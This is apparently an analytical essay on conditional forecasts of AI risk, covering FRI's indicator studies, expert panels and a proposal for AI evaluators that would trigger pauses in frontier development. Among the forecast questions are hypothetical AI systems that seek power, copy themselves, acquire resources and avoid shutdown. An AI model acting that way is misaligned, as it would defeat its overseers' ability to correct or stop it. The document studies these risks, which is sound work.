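An indicator that would settle the ultimate question scores 100% of the maximum, and one that would leave the forecast unchanged scores zero.

One superforecaster's answer to the lockout question was far outside the range of the others. This person put the overall chance of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of a lockout at 0.5%, but would have raised the extinction forecast to 10% if the lockout happened.

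| Lockout by 2030 | Chance | Extinction forecast | KL divergence from 0.1% | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.529 | 0.00264 |
| Doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0002 | 0.00022 |
| Total (VOI) | | | | 0.00286 |

The entropy of a 0.1% forecast is 0.0114, so the question scores 0.00286 / 0.0114, or about 25% of the maximum. The score is high because half of this forecaster's total risk comes from the 0.5% of worlds with a lockout (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%). An indicator that has a 10% chance of occurring and would double the forecast to 0.2% scores only about 0.6%.

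### Interview questions against popular ones

The table gives average scores for some of the questions, as a share of the maximum. The experts did not see every question.

| Question | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is inadequate, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% | – |
| Lockout by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
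| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment, by mid-2027 | Platforms | 0.28% | – |
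| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platforms | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | Platforms | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| US limits computing power before 2050 | Platforms | 0.13% | – |

Among questions that settle by about 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average as the popular ones from the platforms (p = .025). For later questions the ratio was eleven, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions.

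The outlier accounts for some of the near-term advantage but not most of it. Without that person's answer to the lockout question, the average for near-term interview questions falls from 1.2% to about 0.8%, which is still more than six times the 0.12% average for the popular ones.

The comparison is not quite even, though, because FRI chose most of the interview questions for having seemed informative in the one-minute round, and chose the platform questions for their number of users. It also included two interview questions drawn at random from the bottom half of the first round. The superforecasters gave these 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than many of the platform questions. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that platforms don't try to write questions with a high VOI. People may want to know who will win an election for its own sake.

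The ratio of nine also applies only to people who thought extinction very unlikely. The experts rated only two of the popular questions, but they ranked the one about machines matching human intelligence third of the 13 they saw. A question about when human-level AI will arrive is informative to someone who thinks such AI would be very dangerous, even if nobody designed the question for that purpose.

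The interviews brought up subjects that the platforms had neglected. About 20% of the topic labels FRI gave to the interview questions were for harm caused by AI, compared with 7% for a set of 265 platform questions. One of the researchers compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with existing questions, which covered two wholly or mostly, 12 partly, and 17 little or not at all.

### The sixteen scenarios

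To show what forecasters would think if several indicators happened together, which a list of separate indicators can't, FRI took four of the superforecasters' most informative questions: the lockout, the cheap pathogens, the million deaths and the power-seeking AI. Seven superforecasters gave the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of yes/no answers, and the chance of extinction in each. The probabilities of the combinations had to add up to 100%, and a spreadsheet showed each person the overall extinction forecast their answers implied.

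That forecast averaged 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% (10.7 times as high) if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% (0.3 times as high) if none did. A simpler version of the tree includes only the pathogens and the million deaths. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, in which case the extinction forecast would be 6.2%. That scenario accounts for 0.17 percentage points of the 0.94%, almost a fifth of the total risk. If neither happened, the forecast would fall by about half.

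The starting forecast of 0.94% is nearly four times the 0.25% from the earlier survey. Two of the seven people had raised their forecasts in the meantime, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, either because of events or because they had thought through the scenarios. This added about half a percentage point to the group's average. FRI also averaged the scenario probabilities and the extinction forecasts separately before multiplying them, which can give a different total from averaging each person's overall forecast. The multipliers are relative to this starting point, so they are easier to compare between studies than the percentages, but they come from only seven people.

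### How reliable the rankings are

The superforecasters' average score for the lockout question was 3.55%, but it would have been about 0.5% without the outlier. The outlier skews the average multiplier too. The lockout would multiply the outlier's forecast by 100 and the other seven forecasts by about 1 on average, so the group's average is 13. The question about a million deaths also ranked first because of one strong opinion.

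McCaslin and colleagues kept the outliers because one unusual person among eight may represent a real minority in a larger group. This is reasonable for finding candidates for further study, but it makes the order of the list unreliable. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group, and every corrected p-value for the superforecasters was 1.

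The same people also gave different answers at different times. In the one-minute round, two months before the longer survey, the outlier's answers produced scores of 1.8% of the maximum for the lockout question and 43% for the pathogen question. In the longer survey, the scores were 25% and 1.2%. FRI rewrote the pathogen question between the two rounds, but not the lockout question. Across near-term questions, the correlation between scores in the two rounds was only 0.03. Every superforecaster who answered the deep learning revenue question in the one-minute round gave it a score of zero, but it ranked second among near-term questions in the longer survey. Scores for later questions were much more stable.

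FRI was even less successful at predicting what the experts would find informative. In the screening round, it had five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' views well answer on their behalf. The experts later ranked the near-term questions in roughly the reverse order. Their second-ranked near-term question, about AI systems buying goods without human involvement, was one of the two that FRI had picked at random from the bottom half. Many of the questions FRI discarded might therefore have done better than those it kept.

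Even a stable ranking would only describe what forecasters expect to learn. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that settle within two years, and McCaslin and colleagues know of little evidence on whether people are good at conditional forecasts. They suggest asking the participants for new extinction forecasts after the 2030 questions settle, to see whether their forecasts change as they predicted. That would test whether forecasters can predict their own reactions, but not whether the new forecasts were right.

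### What divides skeptics from the concerned

FRI used the same measures in a second project, to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about the risk from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with 11 concerned experts for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The two sides argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view.

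The ultimate question was slightly broader than in the interviews because it also counted a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Participants looked for cruxes, meaning events whose outcome would be known by 2030 and would change one side's forecast or bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. They and the researchers proposed about 250. FRI turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

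FRI calculated the value of discrimination (VOD) to find questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. A question's VOD is the current disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they can expect once the question is resolved. A negative VOD means that the answer would probably increase their disagreement. FRI measured disagreement by adding up how much each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right.

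One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such system. Even so, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5% in expectation, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

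The skeptics' low forecasts explain part of this. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't also believe there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises the forecast to 1%, because that possibility alone would put the current forecast above 0.1%.

On the individual measure, at least half of each group found a question that scored 5% to 10% of the maximum. A score of 5% can represent a large change of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the risk at 25% and considers an event with a 20% chance. The person's forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which scores about 5% by the formula above. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and most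 measures of AI's abilities were not very informative for either group.

Both sides thought very capable AI would probably arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant types of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive would therefore do little to settle the argument about risk unless they also covered what happens afterwards.

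By the end of the project, the skeptics' median forecast had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the reaction of governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, not the skeptics' arguments. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown or halt in AI research now seemed more likely. This drop doesn't give a usable estimate of how much such measures would reduce the risk, because it also had other causes. If it had no other cause, the participant must have expected the measures to cut the risk by more than 30 points, since the probability of the measures can't have risen from zero to 100%.

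Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for forecasts conditional on several cruxes at once. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary of the project that the cruxes are probably related, since power-seeking AI is more likely in a world where AI can write and deploy new AI systems. If two cruxes provided mostly the same information, resolving both would narrow the gap by less than the sum of their separate effects. The 16-scenario survey avoids this problem for its four questions, but adding a fifth would double the number of scenarios to 32.

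### News that changes minds and policies that work

FRI did not require the links in its trees to be causal, and interviewers did not ask whether they were. A tree therefore shows which news would change a forecaster's mind, not what would happen if somebody caused the events in the news. The two can be very different, as in Ana's pair of forecasts about a pause.

The question about aligned AGI resolves "yes" if, by 2070, no AI system both meets certain standards of ability and convinces safety researchers that it is aligned. A "yes" would multiply the experts' forecasts of extinction by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters took a lack of aligned AGI to mean probably no AGI at all.

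To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of no AGI by 2070, a 4% chance of AGI without any aligned system, and a 66% chance of aligned AGI. She puts the risk of extinction at zero in the first case, 1.7% in the second and about 0.28% in the third, so her overall forecast is 0.25%. If she learns that no aligned AGI exists, her forecast falls to 0.2% (4% × 1.7% / 34%), even though she thinks unaligned AGI is about six times as dangerous as aligned AGI. A government that took the lower forecast as a reason to stop alignment research would make unaligned AGI more likely. A ban on AGI would also meet the condition that no aligned AGI exists, but by preventing AGI altogether.

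The experts' answers to the lockout question raise a similar problem. A lockout would multiply their forecasts by 1.9 on average, taking the group's average from 17% to about 32%. Will Aldred, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, found this surprising. A warning of this kind would suggest that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, which would reduce the risk.

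FRI replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not have expected a lockout to provoke a useful response. In the adversarial collaboration, FRI had asked about a series of incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage. The concerned group, which overlapped with the experts in the interview study, gave a lower chance of catastrophe if the incidents happened, mostly for Aldred's reason. A forecast conditional on a warning combines what the event reveals with what it causes. If these two effects are large but nearly cancel out, the VOI is close to zero.

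This makes VOI a poor way to choose between policies. Ana's question about a pause scores only 0.02% of the maximum for AGI by 2032, because her forecasts with and without a pause are 42% and 44%. Yet she believes a pause would reduce the chance of AGI by 20 points. If the chance of a pause were still 25% but didn't depend on the pace of AI progress, a pause would have the same effect, but the question would score about 2.3%, a hundred times higher. A researcher who kept only the questions with the highest VOI might discard the one a legislator most needed answered.

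The low score for American limits on computing power has to be read the same way. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance of limits, and puts the risk of extinction at 0.21% with them and 0.28% without. Her score is about 0.14% of the maximum, almost the same as the superforecasters' average, even though her forecast is a quarter lower with limits. She could get a similar score if her forecast were higher with limits, because VOI measures the size of a change, not its direction.

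That question's wording also makes it less informative about a ban. A limit imposed by a single US local government would count, even if it didn't affect leading AI companies, but a law that stopped dangerous training runs without restricting the general amount of computing power would not.

None of the 75 interview questions is about a pause or a ban on AI development. The closest is about whether an international organization that includes the United States and China will verify standards for AI. Treaties that prohibit some AI technologies appear only in a question about poor cooperation between the two countries, where such a treaty counts as poor cooperation if the United States signs it with other countries but not China. One expert suggested the topic of a war on the scale of the Second World War combined with widespread misinformation, but FRI never turned it into a finished question.

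The interview format probably contributed to the gap. Interviewers usually asked for events that would *raise* the risk, so an expert who thought a pause would make the world safer had little reason to mention it. FRI later asked expert panels about policies directly.

### Cheaper versions and later tests

The method takes a lot of work. Eight people wrote the questions, and rating 13 of them at 20 minutes each takes a forecaster more than four hours. The experts were happy to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce one or two finished questions.

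A single conversation, such as the interview Molly described, may provide some of the benefit. That interview has no screening round or question writers, and it is meant to improve one person's forecast rather than to find questions that would inform many people.

McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that language models could help to conduct interviews, combine the results, and write and filter questions. A model could rate thousands of questions for less than it costs to hire an expert for an afternoon. But in FRI's screening round, even colleagues who had spent a great deal of time with the concerned experts failed to predict which near-term questions those experts would find informative. Before relying on a model that imitated experts, researchers would therefore need to compare its ratings with those of real experts on questions it had not seen them answer.

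In August 2024, FRI opened some of its questions to the public. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) includes the ultimate question, four of the most informative indicators, and a conditional pair linking each indicator to extinction. FRI posted similar questions on Manifold. Having more forecasters could show whether the rankings hold outside a group of eight, although people may find these long, technical questions less fun to answer.

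The indicators will settle in 2030 and 2050, and Metaculus can then annul one branch of each pair. It can't score the other branch until 2100, and no one would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. FRI has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, which finish within hours, so researchers can check enough forecasts against results to see whether people predict better when they are given a condition to assume.

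## Expert panels asked about policies and scenarios

No expert panel seems to have forecast when AGI will arrive under a pause, a ban or a war. Panels have forecast other outcomes under particular policies, such as the risk of an epidemic if governments require safeguards, and they have forecast AGI dates without specifying a policy. The organizers recruit the members and write the conditions. Members usually answer for every condition in one sitting, so the forecasts for different conditions can't go out of date separately, as they can on Metaculus.

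### The AI Pathways workshop

The AI Pathways workshop of 2023 came closest to asking how restrictions would affect AI progress. About 20 participants spent two days on policies that might reduce the risk from AI. Only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus, which published the median forecasts, warned readers not to treat the numbers as authoritative.

In "The Pause Perdures", one of the workshop's four scenarios for 2030, experts have concluded that AGI is a bad idea for now, and laws and social norms keep AI at about the level of GPT-5. In one group's story of how this might happen, terrorists use AI to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads to a treaty against training runs of more than about 10²⁸ operations, and China joins to keep its access to computing power. The organizers used the scenarios to find developments and policies worth asking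 about. They published no forecast of how likely this pause was, and no forecasts conditional on it.

The pairs they did publish concern narrower policies. In the last row of the table, the policy is the outcome.

| Condition | Chance of the condition | Outcome | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power | 15% by 2027 | More than ten leading developers in 2030 | 68% | 51% |
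| API restrictions | 7% by 2027 | AI agents improve themselves | 67% | 90% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 5% by 2027 | AI agents improve themselves | 60% | 90% |
| Moderate AI catastrophe by 2025 | – | US limits on computing power by 2025 | 30% | 10% |

Participants thought limits on computing power would leave more developers at the frontier, because the top labs could no longer pull ahead by using more of it. More competitors might intensify the race, but the group agreed that the limits would probably slow progress enough to outweigh this. The group published no estimate of the slowdown.

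The first row also fits badly with another of the workshop's forecasts. Participants expected about four developers at the frontier when AI first transforms the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, with a 25% chance of more than seven. If both forecasts are for about the same year and use the same way of counting developers, the chance of more than ten should be below 25%, with or without limits. The years may differ, and different people may have answered, but a contradiction of this size is unsurprising with five or six forecasters.

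An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The proposed restrictions would stop language models from calling themselves through an API, so that an AI agent could not keep making itself more capable by rewriting the software around its model. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to publish a model above a certain level of ability.

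Metaculus presented API restrictions as one of the most promising policies, since they lower the forecast of self-improvement by 23 points. Judging by the third row, nearly all of that apparent benefit comes from worlds that also have export controls. Of every 100 worlds, 7 have API restrictions, and 5 of those have export controls too. Self-improvement happens in 67% of the 7, or 4.7 worlds, and in 60% of the 5, or 3 worlds. That leaves 1.7 of the 2 worlds with API restrictions alone, or about 85%, which is close to the 90% without any restrictions. Export controls might account for most of the reduction, or a government prepared to pass both policies might also restrict AI in other ways. One or two changed answers could also overturn this result.

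The last row shows a possible confounder, a moderate catastrophe, which the organizers defined as a disaster that leads a head of state or senior minister of a major power to express concern in public. Suppose such a disaster had a 25% chance of happening by 2025, about the highest figure that fits the 15% forecast for limits by 2027. Half of the worlds with limits would then have had a catastrophe, compared with a fifth of the worlds without limits. The catastrophe and the public's reaction to it would cause some of the difference in AI progress between the two groups.

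### Epidemic risk with and without safeguards

A larger panel considered both AI's abilities and policies that might contain them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. Participants then forecast it again for each of 13 hypothetical abilities that large language models might gain, and for several of these the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. One of these abilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments.

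*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute memo on the study, specifies that AI had to achieve the result in the first quarter of 2026 and that the epidemic had to happen in 2028. The epidemic therefore could not cause the test result, and a late result could not drop out of the comparison.

For the policy question in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert then put the annual risk at 1.25%. The forecast fell to 0.4% if two sets of measures were also in place. AI companies would have to keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training). Major economies would also have to require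 companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

This comparison is better evidence about a policy than an ordinary pair of forecasts, because the panel's question assumes AI has the same ability in both branches. In Ana's forecasts, worlds with a pause also had faster AI progress, which hid most of the pause's effect. The panel's two branches can still differ in other ways, since governments that insist on screening may also be better at containing outbreaks. A panel on AGI dates could use the same design by fixing what AI can do at the start of 2028 and asking when AGI would arrive with and without a pause that year.

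### When a condition comes true early

The median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The forecasts imply that participants thought AI was unlikely to pass the test in time. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes in time can give AI at most a 20% chance of doing so, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The 0.3% therefore averaged mostly over scenarios in which AI failed, and it stopped applying when o3 passed. Participants who stood by their conditional forecasts should then have raised their overall forecasts to 1.5%, unless they had also learned something that lowered their estimate of the risk.

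Later in 2025, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the same risk in 2028, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was still 0.3%, although this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The two panels differed, so individual forecasters may not have contradicted their earlier answers, and some of the 77 may not have heard about o3.

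The test may also have been a weaker sign of danger than the first panel assumed. When people who think an ability is five years away imagine it arriving next year, they may picture an AI that is far ahead in every respect. The AI that passed the test was not necessarily much help to a beginner in a laboratory. In a randomized trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All three were completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the group with only the internet. That is about four people and five people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively.

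Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, as 26 people lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. If a trial of newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median forecast would be 0.7%. Such a trial is closer than a written test to what a would-be attacker has to do, so forecasters have less to imagine when asked about a hypothetical result.

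AI milestones will probably often arrive earlier than panels expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Panels of such people will tend to give AI milestones too low a probability. When a milestone arrives early, they will then have to rely on their forecasts for the scenarios they thought about least.

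A pause could surprise forecasters in the same way. Someone who thinks a pause in 2027 is very unlikely may imagine that only a terrible accident could cause one, and forecast AGI for a world that has just had such an accident. If a legislature instead passed a pause after an ordinary political campaign, that forecast would be based on an accident that hadn't happened.

### The economy under rapid AI progress

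Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used AI progress as the condition. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Each respondent forecast the American economy overall and under three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030, and estimated how likely each scenario was.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days. The average economist gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined chance of 61.4%.

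The median respondent in every group forecast economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official projections. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, from 62% today to 55% by 2050. Respondents attributed only about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million jobs. Attributing the whole fall to AI would therefore roughly double the forecasters' estimate of its effect.

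Asking forecasters separately how likely a scenario is and what would happen under it helps show why they disagree. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. If they agree that rapid progress would bring 3.5% growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 40%, their overall forecasts are 2.15% and 2.6%. If they instead both give rapid progress a 25% chance, but one expects it to bring 2.5% growth and the other 6%, their overall forecasts are about 2.1% and 3%. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different expectations about the effects of rapid progress, contrary to Cunningham's earlier argument that people mainly disagree about the pace of AI. A reliable forecast of how long a pause would delay AGI would therefore not resolve most of the disagreement about the economy.

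The survey also asked how much each of six policies would change growth and workforce participation, both overall and if progress is rapid. Respondents had to estimate the policy's effect, so they had to account for confounders themselves. Nobody can score their answers, but these estimates are closer to what a legislator wants to know than a pair of conditional forecasts. Researchers could likewise ask a panel directly how many months a pause would delay AGI.

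The scenarios reveal little about regulation. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI is able to do, and that laws or social norms might delay its use. A country could therefore ban the use of advanced AI at work and still be in the rapid scenario. If it paused development, it would probably be in the slow scenario, as would a country where the technology had stalled without a pause.

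### AGI dates and restrictions on releases

The largest continuing panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. Its 339 experts answer the same questions as superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

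The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in the eighth survey, in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

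The 2050 date is a conditional forecast, because it leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the two medians puts the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

That is more than 25 years later than the Metaculus median of November 2030. Some of the difference comes from LEAP's demanding standard. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already estimated this task length at 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

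Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Two days after this survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released both, so the order did not count.

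A restriction by 2030, at even odds, would be a much better condition for a pair of conditional forecasts than the unlikely ones on Metaculus, because panel members would have good reason to think about both outcomes. FRI asked the same panel about restrictions and AGI dates within a few weeks of each other, but did not ask for the dates with and without a restriction. It could check whether members who expect early restrictions also expect early AGI, but that would not show how any member thinks a restriction would affect the dates.

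LEAP's definition of AGI would complicate such a pair because it requires the AI to be commercially available. A government that blocked a system's release would delay AGI under this definition, even if a company was already using the system internally.

### Slow progress and a pause

The ninth survey asked experts for the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress, where a catastrophe means that AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' overall forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

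| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | Overall | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |

The overall forecasts lie between those for slow and rapid progress, as the law of total probability requires. FRI describes the increase from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase is more than twelvefold for 2030.

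Progress can be slow for many reasons besides a pause, including technical dead ends, a collapse in investment or a war that destroys chip factories, so the difference between 10% and 2% isn't necessarily the benefit of pausing AI until 2030. Companies might resume quickly after a pause, whereas researchers who have hit a dead end can't speed up again at will. A pause might also give governments time to prepare, and panelists who expected rapid progress to be dangerous often said that rapid progress would leave too little time for that. FRI says only that the scenarios partly identify the extra risk from rapid progress.

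### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

FRI had used the same three scenarios in the first LEAP survey, where the wording of the question caused an argument. FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which FRI reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

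Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if they see almost no chance of "rapid" being the most popular choice. Someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to choose it, should also answer 23%, because that is the average over the two possibilities. Survey answers therefore can't be used to distinguish these opposite views of the future.

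FRI had also left out the words "best match". An AI could fall well short of the rapid scenario's description and still be closer to it than to the moderate one, so the 23% was not a forecast that everything in the description would come true.

One of the researchers defended the method, saying that asking about future votes gives FRI something to score, but agreed that the report should have explained it. FRI then corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. According to comments on FRI's post *Introducing LEAP*, FRI corrected that post too, and a blogger called titotal explained the error. The later study by Karger and colleagues asked respondents for their own probability of each scenario.

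The mistake affected only the weights on the scenarios. A conditional forecast of growth under rapid progress would be unaffected, but anyone who used the 23% to combine such forecasts into an overall figure would have applied the wrong weight.

Another criticism, which matters more for pauses, is that the slow scenario already includes a good deal of progress and respondents had no option below it. The researcher replied that "best match" covers anything slower, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The fast progress that Todd describes has made the scenario easier to reach, at least for software. But the slow category still combines a strict pause, under which household robots might hardly improve, with a world where companies keep developing AI and the results disappoint investors, so forecasts for a pause would need a separate category.

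### A US–China conflict and a treaty

The closest any panel has come to being asked about war is in a survey about who will control AI, not when AGI will arrive. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report this survey, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, ran from April to June 2026. It received 362 responses, mostly from the Council's own members and people at partner institutions, and 237 of these covered every section. Respondents estimated how many organizations would be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. They then judged how various events would change their estimates.

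Fifty-three percent of respondents thought a US–China conflict would concentrate AI in fewer hands, and 43% thought the same of a binding international treaty. Brandt and Segal suggest that respondents may have had Cold War arms control in mind, which limited the number of nuclear powers. The AI Pathways group instead expected limits on computing power to leave more developers at the frontier. Both views could be right, since a treaty can keep newcomers out while a limit on computing power holds the leaders back.

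These answers give the direction of a change but not its size or probability. If 53% of respondents expect a change, they could all expect a tiny one. A "conflict" might also be anything from a blockade to a nuclear war, which would affect the supply of chips very differently.

Brandt and Segal add that an outright conflict would probably speed up AI development, because both governments would invest more and guard their advances. Traders on Manifold, who were thinking about Taiwan's chip factories, thought a war was unlikely to bring AGI closer. A panel could help settle this by forecasting when AGI would arrive if a war destroyed the factories and if it spared them.

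### Forecasts that trigger a pause

The economist Jason Abaluck, who also worked on the study of AI's economic effects, proposes using conditional forecasts to decide when to pause. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) argues that rules based on what AI has already done may take effect too late. Under his proposal, a government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models, called evaluators, with read-only access to every leading lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the lab carries on as planned.

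If the forecast crossed a threshold, the lab would have to pause and undergo a human audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of disaster after resuming had stayed lower for a set period. Abaluck does not specify the threshold, though he says a risk above 10% of extinction within a year would call for immediate action.

He wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting exchange. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The outcome is a biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

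When Abaluck wrote, the best AI forecasters were about as good as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters, so he wanted superforecasters to supplement them. The AI systems have since caught up. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

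Part of Abaluck's system already exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a public dashboard where several AI models forecast catastrophes every week, including under scenarios in which AI advances faster or slower than expected. The models rely on web searches and have no access to the labs' secrets, and no regulation depends on their forecasts.

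Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would learn more from forecasts of how each possible response would change the risk. He starts with simpler forecasts because the effect of a regulation depends on its details. He argues that these forecasts can show that somebody should act, but not what to do.

Even for that purpose, the wording matters. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Releasing the model without further checks then carries a 1% risk of disaster. But suppose the evaluators expect regulators to block nine out of ten dangerous models. Only 2 of every 82 released models would then be dangerous, so P(disaster | release) is about 0.12%. That forecast would not trigger a pause if the threshold were 0.5%. If the regulators relied on it and let the model through, the risk would be 1%.

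Abaluck's evaluators are supposed to assume that the lab's plans go ahead, so they should forecast the 1% figure. But a contract that counts only actual releases rewards them for forecasting 0.12%. Their access to the labs would help, because it would give them most of the regulators' information, which forecasters need for Hanson's remedy for decision markets to work.

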